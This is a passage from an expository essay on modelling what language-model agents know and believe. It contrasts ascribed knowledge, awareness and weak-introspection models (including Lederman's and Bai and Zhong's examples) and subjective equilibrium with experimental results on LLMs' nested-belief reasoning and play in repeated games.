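The models often erred by stopping too early. At the fourth order, 75% of the errors made by Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. Extended reasoning raised the average of the four models in the table to 60.5% at the fourth order. The story contains the same information with or without extended reasoning, so this gain shows that the models are not logically omniscient.

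You and colleagues did better still by dividing the work. A language model listed who saw each event and who saw them see it, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from that list. With extended reasoning, average accuracy on fourth-order beliefs rose to 83.2%. When the researchers supplied correct lists for a subset of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly.

### Knowledge that an observer ascribes

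Computer scientists' standard reply to findings like these is that an agent can know something without computing anything or being able to answer questions. When Halpern and Moses write that a processor knows a message has arrived, they mean that an observer can ascribe this knowledge to it, because the message has arrived in every state compatible with the processor's information. On this view, a language model that gives a wrong answer may still know the right one.

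Suppose an agent's context window contains a 300-page contract in which a clause on page 40 contradicts one on page 210. The agent's equivalence class is well defined and contains every state in which the window would hold exactly this text. The contract is contradictory in all of these states, so the agent knows that the contract is contradictory.

An observer can still use the class to predict what the agent cannot do. For example, an agent with no information about a password cannot change its behaviour depending on what the password is. The observer has to count the model's trained weights as part of the agent's information, because the model may have memorised the password in training.

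But the class doesn't predict whether the agent will notice the contradiction. Even with a short prompt, a model can do much worse than its information allows. In Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games, the prompt listed the payoffs and all the opponent's past moves, and the probe found a good estimate of the opponent's strategy inside the model. In about 95% of games, the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's play. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. The probe could also recover the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in between, although the game had lasted only 15 rounds.

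Uniformity also hardly constrains an agent when the context is long. A long text almost never recurs word for word, and a paraphrase puts the agent in a different class. Even erratic behaviour then counts as a uniform strategy, and no experiment on wording could refute the model. If we instead put all texts with the same meaning in one class, uniformity makes predictions again, but the experiments show that many of them are wrong. We could define intermediate classes by grouping the texts that an agent treats alike. We would have to measure which texts those are, and the contrast between τ-bench and GAIA suggests that the groups would change with the task.

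Ascribed knowledge is therefore better suited to checking that a secret is safe than to designing a plan that depends on an agent's knowing something. An auditor can cautiously assume that the agent knows everything its context implies, but a designer needs evidence that the agent will use what the plan requires it to know.

### Models that assume less

The simplest fix is to replace knowledge with belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an agent can have false beliefs because the states it considers possible need not include the actual one. The agent still believes every consequence of its beliefs and has perfect introspection.

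A richer version ranks the states in an agent's equivalence class by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible states, and if an observation rules those states out, the agent uses the next most plausible ones. A Hanabi player who believed but did not know that a partner would follow a convention could then make sense of the partner's mistakes.

Models of awareness address logical omniscience. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in the 1980s giving each agent a list of the statements it is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a statement only if the statement is on the list and true throughout the agent's equivalence class. An agent can then know both clauses of the contract without knowing that they conflict. The approach keeps ascribed knowledge and adds explicit knowledge, which is more realistic. But the theory doesn't determine what is on the list, so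 the modeller has to find out by testing the agent.

An agent that is unaware of something usually doesn't know that it doesn't know it, so awareness models may also have to give up negative introspection. Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives an example of what can go wrong without it. Three states are equally likely. Player A always knows the state and goes up or down. Player B goes left or right. B scores 3 for going left if A goes down, 2 for going right if A goes up, and nothing otherwise.

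| State | A's move | States B considers possible | B expects from left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | up | 1 and 2 | 1.5, 1 |
| **2** | down | 2 | 3, 0 |
| **3** | up | 2 and 3 | 1.5, 1 |

B recognises state 2 when it occurs but draws no conclusion from failing to recognise it. In state 1, B does not know that the state is 2. B also does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because it cannot rule out being in state 2, where it would have it.

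Going left looks best to B in every state, but over all three states left averages 1 and right averages 4/3. State 2, the only state where left has a positive payoff, appears in all three of B's sets, so B gives it too much weight. A scores 3 with either move when B goes left, so A has no reason to change. Both players are rational in every state, share a prior and commonly believe all this, yet their play is not a correlated equilibrium, as it would have to be with full introspection.

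Lederman recovers some important standard results with a weaker condition called local balancedness. Roughly, an agent meets this condition if each of its sets can be given a weight so that the weights of the sets containing any given state add up to 1. In the example, weights of 1 for {1, 2}, 1 for {2, 3} and −1 for {2} work. Players who meet the condition cannot agree to disagree. One of Lederman's results on correlated equilibrium also requires that no weight be negative, which is impossible in this example. Local balancedness is hard to interpret, and Lederman proves that no logic of belief of the usual kind can define it. It would be difficult to tell whether a language model satisfied the condition, and the agents still believe every consequence of their beliefs.

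Bai and Zhong (2026), in *Beyond Common Knowledge*, separate the features an agent observes from the states it considers possible. An agent rules out a state only if it observes a feature that is impossible there. A warehouse robot that hears the buzzer rules out the state in which the door is closed and the lamp is off. A robot that hears nothing rules out no state, unless the modeller lists silence as a feature. Without that feature, the robot's sets overlap as B's do, and negative introspection fails. The modeller can therefore specify which parts of a text a language model picks up, but the framework still requires the language model to draw every conclusion those parts allow.

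Bai and Zhong also drop the common prior and best responses. In their example, a general named Cao must choose between two roads, one of which hides an ambush. He scores 1 for avoiding the ambush and −1 for walking into it. If he believes there is a probability P that the ambush is on the first road, he takes that road with probability 1 − P. His expected score is (1 − 2P)², which is never negative. This is only what Cao expects, and he can lose on average if his beliefs are wrong, though Bai and Zhong treat it as an advantage of private beliefs. He would also expect at least as much from always taking the road that seems safer. When P is 1/4, he expects 1/4 under their rule and 1/2 from the safer road. The rule can describe agents that don't make the best use of their beliefs, but it removes the usual reason for an agent to keep to its strategy.

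In a subjective equilibrium, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993, each agent best-responds to its own model of its environment. The model must fit what the agent observes, but it can be wrong about the other agents. Suppose robot A stays out of the aisle because it is sure that robot B would block it. If B would actually back off, A would do better to enter, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. But it is a subjective equilibrium, because A never enters and so never sees anything that contradicts its model.

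*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to agents that include themselves in their model of the world. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as those of others, and can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Two copies can then cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because each expects the other to choose as it does. The agents' play approaches a subjective equilibrium of this kind if each initially gives some probability to the true description of itself and its environment, a condition known as a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition by constructing idealised agents that consider every computable universe.

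Language models depart from this theory too. It requires agents to best-respond to their own beliefs, but the models in Sobotka and colleagues' games usually did not. It also requires them to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the repeated games, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

Reasoning from similarity is also unreliable. As noted earlier, GPT-5.2 coordinated no better when told that its partner was an identical copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models can cooperate more when they learn that the other player is similar to them, but that they cooperate less if the prompt expresses the same similarity score as a difference, such as "10% different" instead of "90% similar".
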